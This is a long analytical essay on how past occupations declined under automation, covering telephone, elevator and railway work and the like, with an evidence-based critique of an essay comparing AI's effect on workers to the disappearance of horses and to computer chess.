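| First switch to dial | Number of cities | Average adult population in 1910 |
|---|---|---|
| 1921–1925 | 62 | 117,000 |
| 1926–1930 | 114 | 44,000 |
| 1931–1935 | 67 | 18,000 |
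| 1936–1940 | 60 | 9,000 |
| Not by April 1940 | 2,660 | 4,000 |

By 1940, 98 percent of the 50 largest cities in the sample had at least some dial service. The share was 79 percent for the next 50 cities, 31 percent for those ranked 101 to 500, and 7 percent for the rest.

Feigenbaum and Gross explain this order by the number of possible connections. An exchange with *Q* customers has $Q(Q-1)/2$ possible pairs of callers, so 1,000 customers can form about 500,000 pairs and 10,000 customers about 50 million. If the cost of using operators is proportional to the number of pairs, a machine that cuts this cost by a given percentage saves about a hundred times as much in the larger exchange. As machines improved, they would then become worthwhile in cities long before they did in small towns. In 1940 more than 43 percent of Americans still lived in rural areas, so many small exchanges were left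 to convert.

The order of conversion is strong evidence that size mattered, but costs probably did not rise as steeply as the formula implies, because most pairs of customers never call each other. Between 1902 and 1917, before AT&T had installed any dials, the number of calls in the US rose more than fourfold while the industry's workforce only a little more than tripled, so labor per call fell nationally, although it may have risen in the largest cities. Fixed costs would also explain why large cities converted first, since a large exchange can spread them over more customers.

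The Great Depression and the Second World War slowed the conversion too. Few companies planned new installations during the Depression, and wartime restrictions on copper stopped them almost completely. But Feigenbaum and Gross consider both interruptions too short to explain a delay of several decades.

### Was AT&T a special case?

Many of the usual reasons for slow adoption did not apply to AT&T. It had plenty of capital, capable managers and enormous scale, and it knew the technology well. It also owned Western Electric, which made its equipment, so it could adapt the machines to its needs without bargaining with an outside supplier.

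But AT&T was a regulated monopoly for most of this period, and a company with few competitors may have little reason to cut costs. Regulators also limited AT&T's return on capital, so it might not have been able to keep the savings. Feigenbaum and Gross reply that this regulation encouraged investment in equipment, because a company could use the investment to justify higher prices. Newspapers often reported price increases when a city switched to dial. And if regulation fixed the profit margin, AT&T could raise its profits only by growing, which the overloaded switchboards made difficult.

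They also compare the US with two countries where state-owned postal services ran the telephones. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976, and in Australia the dates were 1912 and 1991. This makes it unlikely that American regulation caused the delay. It doesn't rule out a lack of competition as the cause, since these services faced little competition either.

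Nobody knows how fast a competitive telephone industry would have automated. Some independent companies adopted the machines well before AT&T, which suggests that competition might have helped, but only a handful did so in the first 25 years. Feigenbaum and Gross think competition would probably have slowed automation by dividing each local market among smaller companies. They cite a study that found cement plants were less likely to install fuel-efficient kilns when they had more competitors. But cement plants are very different from telephone companies, and a company whose rivals offer faster service may have to invest even when its own savings are small.

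### How fast operators lost their jobs in each city

Preparing an exchange took two to three years, but the cutover took a few minutes. Workers cut the wires to the manual switchboards and connected the automatic equipment, and customers started dialing.

Similar towns often switched at very different times. Lawrence, a manufacturing town in Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, while Lowell, ten miles away, switched in March 1939. AT&T's regional companies made these decisions themselves, sometimes for reasons that had little to do with the local labor market. This allowed Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, to compare cities that had switched with cities that had not.

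To find the dates, they and their assistants went through more than 26,000 newspaper pages and AT&T's records. They measured employment with individual census records from 1910 to 1940. Their main sample is 2,845 cities with at most 100,000 people in 1920, of which 261 switched before the 1940 census. Cities of this size usually converted all their telephones at once.

The method, called an event study, lines up the cities by the number of years before or after each one's cutover. Without the separate terms for each age group, the equation is

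$$\ln Y_{it} = \sum_s \beta_s D^s_{it} + \zeta_i + \eta_t + \phi X_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

$Y_{it}$ is the number of young women working as operators in city *i* in census year *t*. $D^s_{it}$ is 1 if the cutover happened *s* years earlier and 0 otherwise, so $\beta_s$ measures the effect after *s* years. $\zeta_i$ accounts for lasting differences between cities, and $\eta_t$ accounts for changes that affected all cities. $X_{it}$ allows large and small cities to develop differently over time, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the unexplained remainder.

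The number of young operators grew moderately in the decades before a cutover, then fell by 50 to 80 percent. Feigenbaum and Gross reported the same range in their working paper, first issued in 2020. The fall lasted, and it was immediate when they grouped the cities into two-year periods.

The lower end of the 50 to 80 percent range is better supported. In their study of AT&T's delay, Feigenbaum and Gross estimate the effect of a cutover on the logarithm of the number of operators. Converted to percentages, their results imply a fall of about 41 percent for women aged 16 to 25 and 36 percent for women of all ages, although the text describes the second figure as nearly 50 percent. The 50 to 80 percent estimate covers only young women who were white and born in the US, as most operators were, and it uses somewhat different methods. A cutover evidently removed a large part of the workforce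 at once, but not all of it in a typical city. The operators who stayed were older on average, because the remaining services needed more experience.

### What happened to the operators

Feigenbaum and Gross also followed individual women from one census to the next. This is normally difficult because most women changed their surnames when they married, so the researchers used family trees that amateur genealogists had put online. They found about 27,000 operators in two successive censuses and compared them with working women of similar age and background from the same neighborhoods.

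Operators whose city switched to dial were 8 percentage points less likely than operators elsewhere to still be telephone company operators at the next census. Operators elsewhere were more likely than their neighbors to have that job at the next census, and the switch to dial cut this gap by about a third. The switch hurt operators over 25 most, making them about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Among operators of all ages who still had a job, those from cities that switched were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation.

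In 1933, the Women's Bureau, a federal agency, published a survey of 78 displaced operators. A year after losing their jobs, 18 were working for the telephone company again and 33 had found work in other industries. Many had been unemployed in between and now earned less.

These effects are smaller than the fall in jobs might suggest. Up to 40 percent of operators left in a typical year anyway, so a company could cut many jobs just by not replacing those who quit. AT&T also hired temporary operators in the months before a cutover.

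Young women who entered the labor market later did much better. Their employment rate did not change measurably after a cutover, nor did the share who were married or in school. Among working women aged 16 to 25, the share employed as telephone operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share in restaurant work rose by 0.8 points and the share in secretarial work by 0.5 points. The youngest tended to end up in the lower-paid jobs.

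The estimated change in employment is close to zero, but the margin of error is wide enough to include a loss as large as the number of operator jobs that disappeared. In the cities that the Depression had hit hardest, employment fell after a cutover. Future workers seem to have adjusted well when other employers were hiring, but the evidence doesn't show that automation was harmless to them.

### Why national figures changed slowly

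Despite these local losses, the national number of operators in the telephone industry rose 35 percent, from 135,000 in 1920 to 182,000 in 1930. By then, 32 percent of the telephones in AT&T's system had dials, but the network was growing so fast that exchanges without machines hired more operators than the converted ones lost.

AT&T's system went from mostly manual to mostly automatic during the 1930s, and by 1940, 60 percent of its telephones had dials. The number of operators in the telephone industry had fallen to 153,000, but hotels, hospitals and other organizations with their own switchboards had increased their number of operators from 23,000 to 41,000 over the decade. Counting both groups, the occupation shrank by only about 5 percent.

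So a machine can remove much of a role at one site overnight while the occupation as a whole grows, and then slowly declines, over decades. Workers at any one site can learn little from the national trend about how much warning they will get. An operator in Lawrence who looked at national employment in 1924, a few months before her exchange switched to dial, would have seen a growing occupation.

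The speed of the earlier conversions was a poor guide to how quickly the rest of the country would follow. In 1940 Rose Sullivan testified to a congressional committee that within a few years telephone service would be "thoroughly and completely mechanized", but the last conversion came 38 years later. Even if the share of telephones with dials had kept rising as fast as in the 1930s, it would not have reached 100 percent until about 1954. The Second World War stopped new installations, and most of the remaining exchanges were small ones where a machine saved much less than it had in the cities.

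## What triggered the faster endings of other roles?

Telephone operators took about seventy years to go from their peak to near disappearance. Several other roles ended sooner, or declined slowly and then lost most of their remaining jobs within a few years. An event seems to explain each of these endings: a strike for elevator operators, a union contract for newspaper typesetters, a technical standard for film projectionists, a safety finding for flight engineers and an arbitration award for locomotive firemen. Most of these events did help set the date, but the case is weakest for the elevator strike, which is probably the best known.

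### Elevator operators

An early elevator operator drove the car by hand, judged when to stop it level with the landing, and opened and closed the doors. Engineers automated these tasks one at a time. Inventors patented push-button controls between 1886 and 1895, according to Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, and private houses used them first. *Otis Elevator Company, Inc*, a history of the leading manufacturer, dates self-leveling cars to 1915 and automatic control of stops and speed to 1924. In 1925, Otis engineers applied to patent a system in which the operator only pressed floor buttons, worked the doors and started the car, according to Elevator World. Later that year they applied to patent a version without an operator.

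These machines suited apartment houses better than busy offices. The earliest ones answered one call at a time, so everyone else had to wait until the car was free. The 1925 system could collect all the passengers going the same way, but Gray, in *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, notes that passengers still had to open and close the doors. Some buildings kept operators for the morning, noon and evening rush hours and let passengers run the elevators in between. Operators for two elevators running day and night cost about $4,000 a year in the 1920s, so owners already had a reason to automate further.

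Otis introduced an electronic system for commercial buildings in 1948 and a version that needed no attendant in 1950. A computer directed the cars as a group, adjusted their schedules to the traffic, and sent full cars past floors where people were waiting. The first building to use it was an 11-story office block in Dallas, according to Otis' *Our history*. TIME's *Goods & Services* reported Otis' claim that the system cost only 2.5 percent more to install than elevators with operators.

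The first working machine therefore dates from around 1890 for a private house, the 1920s for an apartment building and 1950 for a busy office. Employment began to fall around 1950. Census Bureau figures show 41,000 elevator operators in 1920, 97,000 in 1950, 77,000 in 1960 and 37,000 in 1970. The decline was faster in New York, where a union president put the number of operators at 35,000 in 1950 and 10,000 in 1963, a fall of 71 percent, according to Realtime1960s' *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction* (1963).

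On September 24, 1945, 15,000 elevator operators, doormen, porters and other building workers went on strike in New York. The historian Joshua Freeman writes in *Working Class New York* that the strike kept more than 1.5 million people from their normal work for a week and cost the economy an estimated $100 million. Henn (2015), in *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism*, describes it as the turning point, after which building owners demanded a change and the industry set out to win over the public.

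But in 1945 owners of busy office buildings could not yet buy an elevator that did the operator's whole job. The strike may have encouraged Otis to finish one, and because the settlement favored the strikers, it may also have made operators more expensive. Otis had already been working on the problem for twenty years, however, and the first installation was in Dallas, which was not part of the strike. New York still had 35,000 operators five years after the strike.

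Fear of driverless elevators held up the last step of automation for a few years, but it can't explain most of the fifty-plus years that Henn says the public took to become comfortable with them. Push-button elevators were already common in apartment houses, private residences and small office buildings before the Second World War. In 1954 *The New Yorker*, quoted in Elevator World's *Talking Elevators*, reported that most elevators going into big new buildings could run automatically, but that owners would employ operators until tenants were brave enough to push the buttons themselves. Westinghouse and Otis added recorded voices that told passengers what to do. By 1956, according to the Otis company history, the owners of every major commercial building with Otis elevators wanted the automatic equipment.

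Wages better explain how fast owners then converted. Otis projected that each car would save $7,000 a year in labor, and it did about $20 million worth of conversions in 1956. Realtime1960s describes plans for the Empire State Building that imply a similar saving. The building's managers intended to spend $2 million on 58 automatic elevators, dismiss 65 of their 100 operators and recover the cost within five years. At $7,000 a car, 58 cars would save $406,000 a year and repay the investment in 4.9 years.

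The last tasks left to elevator operators were reassuring passengers, giving directions and noticing strangers, which had little to do with moving the car. Some New York buildings now use cameras and a doorman watching the screens to notice strangers. Elevator World's *The Same as It Was* describes the few remaining operators, who work in deep subway stations, at a racecourse where they discreetly check wristbands, and in historic elevators that still need a driver.

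### Newspaper typesetters

Typesetters turned a newspaper's text into metal type and assembled it into pages. The Linotype machine, which newspapers first used in 1886, cast a whole line at once instead of single letters. APWU's *Newspaper Union Survives 150 Years of Changes, Then All But Disappears* (2003) says the machine created jobs, because faster typesetting let newspapers print more pages. The Census Bureau counted 182,000 compositors and typesetters in 1950 and 163,000 in 1970.

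Computerized typesetting arrived in the 1950s and 1960s. Newspapers that kept unions out, such as the *Los Angeles Times*, rushed to install it, according to Sherman's *The Long Goodbye*. In New York, the printers' union delayed it. *The New York Times* first planned to switch in 1964, but *Bogus! When Typesetters Were Paid To Set Copy That Was Thrown Away* (2019) recounts that the city's publishers bargained away their right to new automation in 1965, after a 114-day strike in 1962–63. The *New York Post* gave up its typesetting computer when the union demanded half of the wage savings, according to TIME's *Newsmen v. Printers*. Union rules also protected useless work, such as resetting advertisements that had arrived already set and then melting the type.

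In 1974, the union accepted unlimited automation at the New York papers, and in return the publishers effectively guaranteed the jobs of 1,785 workers, 810 of them at the *Times*, according to History of Information's *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation*. TIME's *New York Goes Modern* reported that members approved the eleven-year contract by 1,009 votes to 41. The *Times* last set an issue by Linotype on July 2, 1978.

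The *Washington Post* signed a similar contract in 1974, when it had about 1,000 printers. Buyouts soon reduced that number to about 800, and about 500 were left when the paper set its last Linotype page in October 1980. The last printers accepted severance packages after late 2000. The guarantee thus let the *Post* replace its machines in six years while some printers stayed for more than 25 years.

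The contracts only partly explain the dates in New York and Washington. The *Miami Herald* employed nonunion printers, so it had no such agreement to wait for, yet it unplugged its last Linotype on July 26, 1976, only two years before *The New York Times*. The journalist Otis White reported in 1984 for the Alicia Patterson Foundation that most newspapers bought their computer systems in the early or mid-1970s. Union resistance clearly kept computers out of New York in the 1960s, but by the mid-1970s it was probably delaying the *Times* by only a few years relative to many other papers.

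The *Miami Herald* needed about 225 printers before computers began producing its columns of type, and 120 afterwards. People still had to cut out the columns and paste them onto pages. An average person could learn this in six months, whereas the old apprenticeship took five years. Editors would later design whole pages on a screen, and one manager expected that to cut the 120 printers to about 35.

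Some of the remaining work moved to journalists. Helen Zalph, a printer at the New York *Daily News*, said in a 1981 interview that reporters could now correct text on their own terminals without the printers' knowledge (History Matters, *They Have Largely Destroyed The Pride Of Craft*). Half as many printers were handling almost twice as much work, nearly a fourfold rise in output per printer.

The typesetters' decline was steep but took decades. Membership of their union, which also included some other newspaper workers, fell from 114,000 in 1968 to 101,000 in 1974 and 77,000 in 1982. According to APWU, the union had about 45,000 members in 1986, and its successor organization had fewer than half that number in 2003.

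### Film projectionists

A projectionist threaded film through the projector, tended the lamp and switched to a second projector when a reel ran out, about every twenty minutes. Theaters eliminated most of the lamp-tending and switching first. Xenon lamps needed much less attention than the older carbon arcs, and large platters could hold an entire film, so one projectionist could look after several screens.

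The number of projectionists in the Census Bureau's figures rose from 10,000 in 1920 to 27,000 in 1950, then fell to 18,000 in 1960 and 16,000 in 1970. The fall in the 1950s was mostly due to lower demand, as television drew audiences away and theaters closed. So by the definition used for the other roles, the projectionists' decline started half a century before projectors could work without film.

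That machine was the digital projector, which was first used to show a major film commercially in 1999. Adoption was slow at first because theaters would pay for the new projectors while distributors would save the cost of making and shipping prints. Theaters also didn't want to buy equipment that might not play every studio's films. In 2005 a joint venture of the large Hollywood studios published a common technical specification, and the studios agreed to pay fees that helped theaters finance the equipment.

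Even then the change took several years to speed up. About a fifth of American screens were digital at the end of 2009. The success of *Avatar*, released that December, gave theaters another reason to convert, because they could charge more for digital 3D. By the end of 2013 more than nine in ten screens were digital. Studios were also starting to withdraw film prints, so a theater that kept its old projector would soon have had few new releases to show.

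A digital movie is a file, and software can start it on schedule, dim the lights and open the curtain. Managers began loading the files and building the playlists, and outside technicians took over much of the maintenance. By the late 2010s only a few thousand projectionists remained in the United States, some at theaters and archives that still showed film.

### Flight engineers

On large airliners of the 1950s and 1960s, a flight engineer sat behind the two pilots and managed the engines, fuel, electrical power, hydraulics and cabin pressure. American regulations required a flight engineer from 1948 on airliners with a maximum takeoff weight above 80,000 pounds. In the mid-1960s regulators replaced the weight limit with an assessment of crew workload, and the short-haul DC-9 entered service in 1965 with two pilots and no flight engineer.

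The pilots' union resisted two-person crews on other aircraft. Regulators certified the Boeing 737 for two pilots in 1967, but United Airlines flew it with three people for more than a decade under its agreement with the union, although the third had little to do. By the late 1970s manufacturers were designing much larger aircraft in which electronics would monitor the engines and other systems and alert the pilots when something needed attention.

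President Reagan appointed a task force to settle the dispute. In July 1981 it concluded that two pilots could fly the new generation of airliners safely and that safety did not justify a third crew member. The finding was advisory, but it settled the matter because the union had agreed to abide by it. Boeing redesigned the cockpit of its 767 for two pilots, and airlines began flying it in 1982. The long-range 747-400 followed in 1989. Its cockpit had 365 lights, gauges and switches, down from 971 in earlier 747s.

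The finding ended the role only in new aircraft. Airlines could fly existing airliners with three-person cockpits for decades, and replacing the cockpits was expensive. Northwest Airlines carried passengers on DC-10s with flight engineers until 2007, and the cargo airline FedEx flew its last Boeing 727 in 2013. The Census Bureau's long historical series has no separate line for flight engineers, so these aircraft retirements are a better guide to the role's decline than any national headcount. Many flight engineers at US airlines were junior pilots waiting for a pilot's seat, which made losing the role easier for them than for typesetters.

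### Locomotive firemen

A fireman on a steam locomotive shoveled coal, kept the boiler supplied with water and watched for signals on the side the engineer could not see. Mechanical stokers and oil-fired boilers removed much of the shoveling. Diesel locomotives, which had no fire to tend, began hauling heavy freight in trials in 1939 and outnumbered steam locomotives on American railroads by 1952.

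Firemen stayed on board diesel locomotives because their union had won an agreement in 1937, when diesels were still rare, that most of them would carry a fireman. The remaining duties were keeping a lookout, relieving the engineer, and doing minor checks and repairs. The job also served as training for future engineers. The union argued that having a second person on lookout made trains safer. The railroads said they were paying for unnecessary work, and in 1959 they began a national campaign to end the practice.

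Congress ordered arbitration in August 1963 to prevent a national strike. That November, the arbitrators allowed the railroads to eliminate up to 90 percent of firemen's positions on freight and yard diesels. Firemen with at least ten years' service could keep their jobs until they left or were promoted. A further agreement in 1972 let the railroads phase out most of the remaining positions as firemen retired.

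Every locomotive had an engineer throughout this period, so the number of engineers gives a rough measure of how much the railroads were running. The table uses the Census Bureau's figures:

| Year | Firemen | Engineers | Firemen per 100 engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 91,000 | 113,000 | 81 |
| 1950 | 57,000 | 74,000 | 77 |
| 1960 | 39,000 | 60,000 | 65 |
| 1970 | 14,000 | 50,000 | 28 |

Between 1920 and 1960 the number of firemen fell by 57 percent and the number of engineers by 47 percent, so most of the firemen's decline came from changes that affected both jobs. During the 1960s the number of firemen fell by 64 percent and the number of engineers by only 17 percent. The diesel had eliminated most of the firemen's old work years earlier, and the award turned that into job losses.

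### Comparing the intervals

The next table compares the five roles with telephone operators. The dates are approximate, and several depend on what counts as a working machine or as the start of a decline.

| Role | Adoption lag | Displacement time | Fastest phase | Main trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone operators | 30 years (1889–1919) | 70 years or more, from about 1930 | Large losses in a city at its cutover | Machines that could match operators in large cities |
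| Elevator operators | 6 years in busy offices (1950–56), about 60 from the first patents | More than 20 years, from 1950 | 71% fall in New York in 13 years | Automatic control of groups of elevators |
| Typesetters | 10–15 years (early 1960s to mid-1970s) | About 30 years, from 1968 | Nearly half of one paper's printers in a single changeover | Cheaper computers, and contracts that guaranteed jobs |
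| Projectionists | About 11 years (1999–2010) | About 70 years, from 1950 | Film went from four-fifths of screens to under a tenth in 4 years | A common standard and help with financing |
| Flight engineers | About 17 years (1965–82) | About 25 years, from the early 1980s | Nearly all new large airliners within a decade | The 1981 safety finding |
| Locomotive firemen | About 13 years for diesels (1939–52) | More than 50 years, from 1920 | 64% fall between 1960 and 1970 | The 1963 arbitration award |

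Few of these endings were quick when measured from the start of the decline. The projectionist and fireman roles took about as long to end as the telephone operator role, because falling demand had been shrinking the first two long before the final change. The fast part usually lasted between four and thirteen years, depending on what employers had to replace and what they had promised their workers. A theater could install a new projector in days, whereas an airline would keep an aircraft for twenty or thirty years.

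The number of people in a role can also fall much later than the amount of work. The *Post*'s remaining printers stayed on the payroll for twenty years after the last Linotype page, and the arbitrators let long-serving firemen stay on diesels, which had no fire to tend. In both cases the employer stopped hiring long before the last worker left, so people looking for a first job were affected much earlier than the employment figures suggest.

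None of the five roles ended because machines took over all of its tasks. Passengers press the elevator buttons, editors lay out pages, theater managers load films, pilots respond to engine warnings, and locomotive engineers keep their own lookout. Machines reduced the work until other people could easily take on what was left. The flight engineer and fireman roles would hardly count as whole-role automation, but the people in them still lost their jobs.

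### Better machines and removed obstacles

Elevator and telephone operators lost their roles mainly because machines became good enough for the hardest common version of the job. Elevators without operators had existed for decades, but none could handle the morning rush in an office tower. Once one could, owners began converting within a few years, and no law or contract had to change first.

For the other four roles, a capable machine existed some time before the role ended, but employers were waiting for something else. New York publishers needed the union's consent, theaters needed a standard and someone to share the cost, airlines needed agreement that two pilots were enough, and railroads needed release from a promise made in 1937. In such cases, progress in the machines is a poor guide to when a role will end, because the machines can improve for years without affecting employment.

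Even so, the date of a contract or an award partly reflects how good the machine had become. A better machine makes an obstacle more expensive to keep, so employers offer more to remove it. Publishers would not have guaranteed 1,785 jobs in exchange for a computer that saved them little. The railroads began their campaign against firemen when diesels had almost completely replaced steam and they were paying firemen they didn't need. If the New York printers had refused in 1974, their employers would very likely have made a better offer or forced a confrontation within a few years.

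Removing an obstacle to automation also achieves little until the machine can do the job. Even if the 1945 strike made New York's building owners more eager to replace their elevator operators, they could not do so in their busiest buildings until 1950.

### Which endings could people have predicted?

People close to these jobs often foresaw the direction of change but misjudged the date, sometimes by decades. The firemen's union must have seen the danger by 1937, when it negotiated a place for firemen on diesel locomotives, and that agreement held for 26 years. Anyone who expected in 1926 that Otis's operatorless elevator would soon eliminate operators would have been wrong, because their number kept rising until about 1950.

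Experts also made the opposite error. In May 1950 Joshua Shirley, a construction supervisor at Otis, applied for a patent on a system in which operators would control elevators remotely by television. Elevator World's *1950s Innovations in Elevator Cab Design* reports that he considered elevators without operators impractical in office buildings with heavy traffic. Otis installed elevators without operators in Dallas that same year. In 1952 elevator operators told *The Philadelphia Inquirer* that automatic lifts would not replace them for many, many years. Operators in 1926 would have had about as much reason to make that prediction, and they would have been right.

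Forecasts became much better once the machine was in service and the last obstacle was gone. In 1963 the president of the building workers' union expected New York's elevator operators to be gone within a decade. Their number had already fallen by more than two-thirds. In 1974 the *Washington Post*'s printers signed a contract that treated the end of their craft as inevitable. After July 1981 anyone could estimate how long flight engineers' jobs would last from the age of the aircraft.

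The obstacles were usually visible too. Everybody in the newspaper business knew what the New York printers' union was preventing, and the studios had discussed a common digital standard for years. Outsiders could not easily tell when the parties would settle. An observer who listed the obstacles and asked how much each cost the employer would have learned more than one who followed only the technology, but could still have been wrong about the timing by five or ten years.

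### Why the table can't give the odds

These six roles are in the table because they ended or nearly did, so they can't show how often roles end. The table would look the same if machines ended one role in ten or one in a thousand. Bessen counted only one clear case of automation, which shows how misleading a handful of famous cases can be.

The triggers have the same problem. Anyone who starts from an ending and looks back a few years can usually find a strike, a contract or a new rule, and will rarely check how often such events happen without ending anything. The 1945 elevator strike was one of many in New York that year and the next. Freeman also describes a weeklong walkout by 10,000 painters and a tugboat strike in February 1946 that the mayor called "the worst threat ever made to the city". New York still has painters and tugboat crews, which suggests that disruption on that scale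 is not enough to end a role.

Selection can also distort the durations. People remember a newspaper that changed its whole production process overnight but seldom write about an occupation that shrank by 2 percent a year until the census merged it with another. The intervals in the table probably make endings look more sudden, and more closely tied to one event, than they usually are.

A fair estimate would follow every role that a machine could almost entirely perform by a given date, including the roles that survived. Nobody seems to have compiled such a list, and it would be hard to do because employers rarely announce that they could replace a whole role but have decided to keep it. The six cases can still show how long a role takes to end once the process is under way, and that adoption of a capable machine may be delayed for a decade or more until there is a contract, a standard or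 a ruling.

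## Can steady progress in machines cause sudden replacement?

Several of the roles above ended when a contract or a ruling removed an obstacle. A role could also end abruptly just because the machine overtakes the person after decades of gradual improvement. Andy Jones, one of the first researchers at Anthropic, makes this argument about AI in *Horses* (December 2025), an essay that began as a five-minute talk that summer.

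Jones writes that engines got about 20 percent better each decade for two centuries, which for most of that time made no difference to horses. Then, between 1930 and 1950, 90 percent of American horses disappeared. Computer chess improved by 50 rating points a year for forty years. In 2000 a grandmaster could expect to win 90 percent of games against a computer, and ten years later the same grandmaster would lose 90 percent. His third example is his own work answering colleagues' technical questions, most of which Anthropic's model Claude took over in about six months. Jones hopes that people will get the two decades that horses had, but he expects them to have much less time.

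The general idea is sound, but the horse and chess figures both make replacement look faster than it was.

### How fast horses disappeared

The table shows the number of horses and mules on American farms, from the agricultural censuses in USDA's *Horses and Mules* (USDA is the US Department of Agriculture):

| Year | Horses and mules on farms | Change since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 25.2 million | |
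| 1930 | 18.9 million | −25% |
| 1940 | 13.9 million | −26% |
| 1950 | 7.6 million | −45% |
| 1959 | 3.0 million | −61% |

The number of horses fell by 60 percent between 1930 and 1950, not by 90 percent as Jones says. By 1959 it was 88 percent below its 1920 level of 25 million, whereas Jones says that 93 percent of those horses had gone "not very long after" 1920. The decline was fairly steady, at about 5 or 6 million horses a decade.

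Horses in towns and cities disappeared earlier and much faster. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) cites estimates of 3.45 million horses and mules off farms in 1910, 2.13 million in 1920 and 380,000 in 1925. That 89 percent fall in fifteen years is even faster than Jones claimed. The number of farm horses barely changed at first. USDA's *Horses, Mules, and Motor Vehicles* (1925) gives 19.8 million in both 1910 and 1920, while the number of horses elsewhere fell by almost half.

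Horses disappeared from streetcars even earlier. Animals pulled the cars on 69.7 percent of American street railway track in 1890 and on 1.1 percent in 1902, according to census figures in Chest of Books' *Single Track Mileage And Per Cent Which Each Class Is Of*. *Street-railways* shows that as electric cars took over in Massachusetts, the horses' share of the track fell from 74 percent in 1890 to 8 percent in 1895. Yet the number of horses off farms rose slightly between 1900 and 1910, presumably because they still pulled wagons and carriages that didn't run on rails.

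Machines replaced horses on streetcars in the 1890s, in most other city transport between 1910 and 1925, and in farm work over the following decades. The first two changes were sudden, but the total decline across all uses looks gradual and took more than half a century.

### Why farms took forty years

The gasoline tractors of the 1900s were huge, and they could plow but not cultivate a field where crops were already growing. Olmstead and Rhode describe how manufacturers removed such limits one at a time. The Farmall of 1924 was the first general-purpose tractor that could work between rows of crops, and it had a power take-off, which let the engine drive the equipment it towed. Rubber tires, which one manufacturer introduced on its new models in 1932, made tractors useful for hauling. By the early 1940s most farms no longer needed horses for anything.

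Until tractors could do all of the horses' work, farmers who bought one seldom got rid of their horses. In 1940, four-fifths of the farms with a tractor also had horses or mules, but by 1954 only about a third did. The number of animals fell fastest in percentage terms after 1940, when tractors could do the last of their tasks, although wartime and postwar demand for tractors also contributed.

Prices also slowed the change. As tractors spread, horses became cheaper, and by 1925 a mature horse cost less than half as much in real terms as in 1915. Feed prices also fell, partly because there were fewer horses to feed. Olmstead and Rhode think these price drops explain why earlier studies kept finding little difference in cost between horses and tractors.

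Breeders cut back much faster than the total number of horses suggests. In six important breeding states, the number of licensed stallions and jacks (male donkeys, for breeding mules) had typically fallen by the mid-1920s to less than a third of its level ten years earlier. From then on, horses made up only 15 to 30 percent of investment in new farm power, except in the worst years of the Depression. The existing animals lived on, and their average age rose from about 9 years in 1923 to more than 12 in 1935. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba 1959) reports that two-thirds of the farms still using work animals in 1956 used them on fewer than ten days that year.

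This supports Jones better than the figures he chose. Within about ten years, most of the money spent on new farm power was going to tractors, and much of the remaining delay came from the long lives of the animals farmers already owned. Employers can change their hiring just as fast while their existing employees stay for decades, as the newspaper printers did.

But the horse's decline is a poor example of *steady* progress. Jones's rate for engines is reasonable, even a little low. The economist DeLong, in *The Vibe-Horsing Coal-&-Steam Revolution of the 1700s*, cites estimates that steam engines turned 0.5 percent of their fuel's energy into work around 1750 and 20 percent by 1900, an improvement of about 28 percent a decade. But steam engines mostly did different work from horses, and railways even created work for horses, which were needed to cart goods to and from the stations. *Learning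 (more) from horse employment history* reports that the number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester fell from 29 to one within about three years of the railway's arrival, while the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

Cars, trucks and tractors replaced horses because small gasoline engines made them practical, and these machines improved much faster than 20 percent a decade. In January 1922 alone, Ford cut the price of its tractor from $625 to $395. So engines existed for a long time without replacing horses mostly because small gasoline engines were not yet available.

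### What the chess ratings imply

Chess fits the argument better, because the programs improved steadily and played the same game as people. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* (2020) examined the rating of the best program on a Swedish list from 1984 to 2018. It found no jump equal to more than ten years of ordinary progress, and the most notable one, in 2008, was equal to four years.

Players' ratings use the Elo system, in which the difference between two ratings predicts the result. If a player's rating is *d* points above the opponent's, the player's expected score per game is

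$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

If a win counts as 1 and a draw as half, a player's expected score against an equally rated opponent is 50 percent. A program rated 800 points below a grandmaster scores about 1 percent. If its rating rises by 50 points a year, its expected score reaches 9 percent after eight years and 50 percent after sixteen. The rating rises steadily, but most of the gain in score comes in the second eight years.

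At 50 points a year, the same formula gives a little over 15 years for the change, rather than Jones's ten. An expected score of 90 percent requires a lead of $400 \log_{10} 9$, or about 382 points, and a score of 10 percent means trailing by the same amount, so the program has to gain about 763 points. After ten years the grandmaster would still score 34 percent. To complete the change in ten years, programs would have had to gain about 76 points a year.

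His starting date is also too late. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Vladimir Kramnik, who took Kasparov's title in 2000, drew a match with the program Deep Fritz in 2002 and lost to a later version in 2006. So the best players and the best programs were roughly equal in the early 2000s, and no grandmaster could have expected to win 90 percent of games against the best programs. If the two were exactly equal in 2002 and programs gained 50 points a year, the best players would have scored 90 percent in about 1994 and 10 percent in about 2010.

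### How long people could still help a chess program

Chess players could still improve a program's results after it became stronger than them. In 1998 Kasparov played a match in which both players could consult a computer. In 2005 two amateurs using three computers won an online tournament open to people, programs and teams of both, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. In a large tournament of this kind in 2014, seventeen years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, teams of people and programs still won more games than programs alone.

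The advantage probably disappeared in the next few years. It is hard to say exactly when, because few tournaments gave teams and lone programs equal hardware, and games at this level usually end in a draw. In Cotra's terms, programs reached parity with the best players in the early 2000s and supremacy perhaps ten to twenty years later. People could still improve the programs' play for more than a decade after they started losing to them.

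People also still play chess professionally. The New Atlantis describes Magnus Carlsen winning the human championship in London while programs played one another in continuous online tournaments. Spectators want to watch people, so a stronger program does not replace a grandmaster the way a tractor replaces a horse. AI research differs from chess in this respect, because few customers of an AI company care who wrote its training code.

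### The threshold mechanism

Suppose a buyer can use either a person or a machine for a piece of work and always picks the cheaper, after allowing for quality. If the machine's cost falls smoothly from 1 percent above the person's to 1 percent below, the buyer goes from never using the machine to always using it. If all buyers were alike, they would all switch at the same time.

They are not alike, and neither are the uses. A large flat field suited a tractor long before a small cotton plot did, so each use has its own break-even point. Suppose the machine's relative cost falls by a factor *m* each year, and the break-even points of the middle 80 percent of uses span a factor *k*. Then the machine's share of uses goes from 10 to 90 percent in

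$$T = \frac{\log k}{\log m}$$

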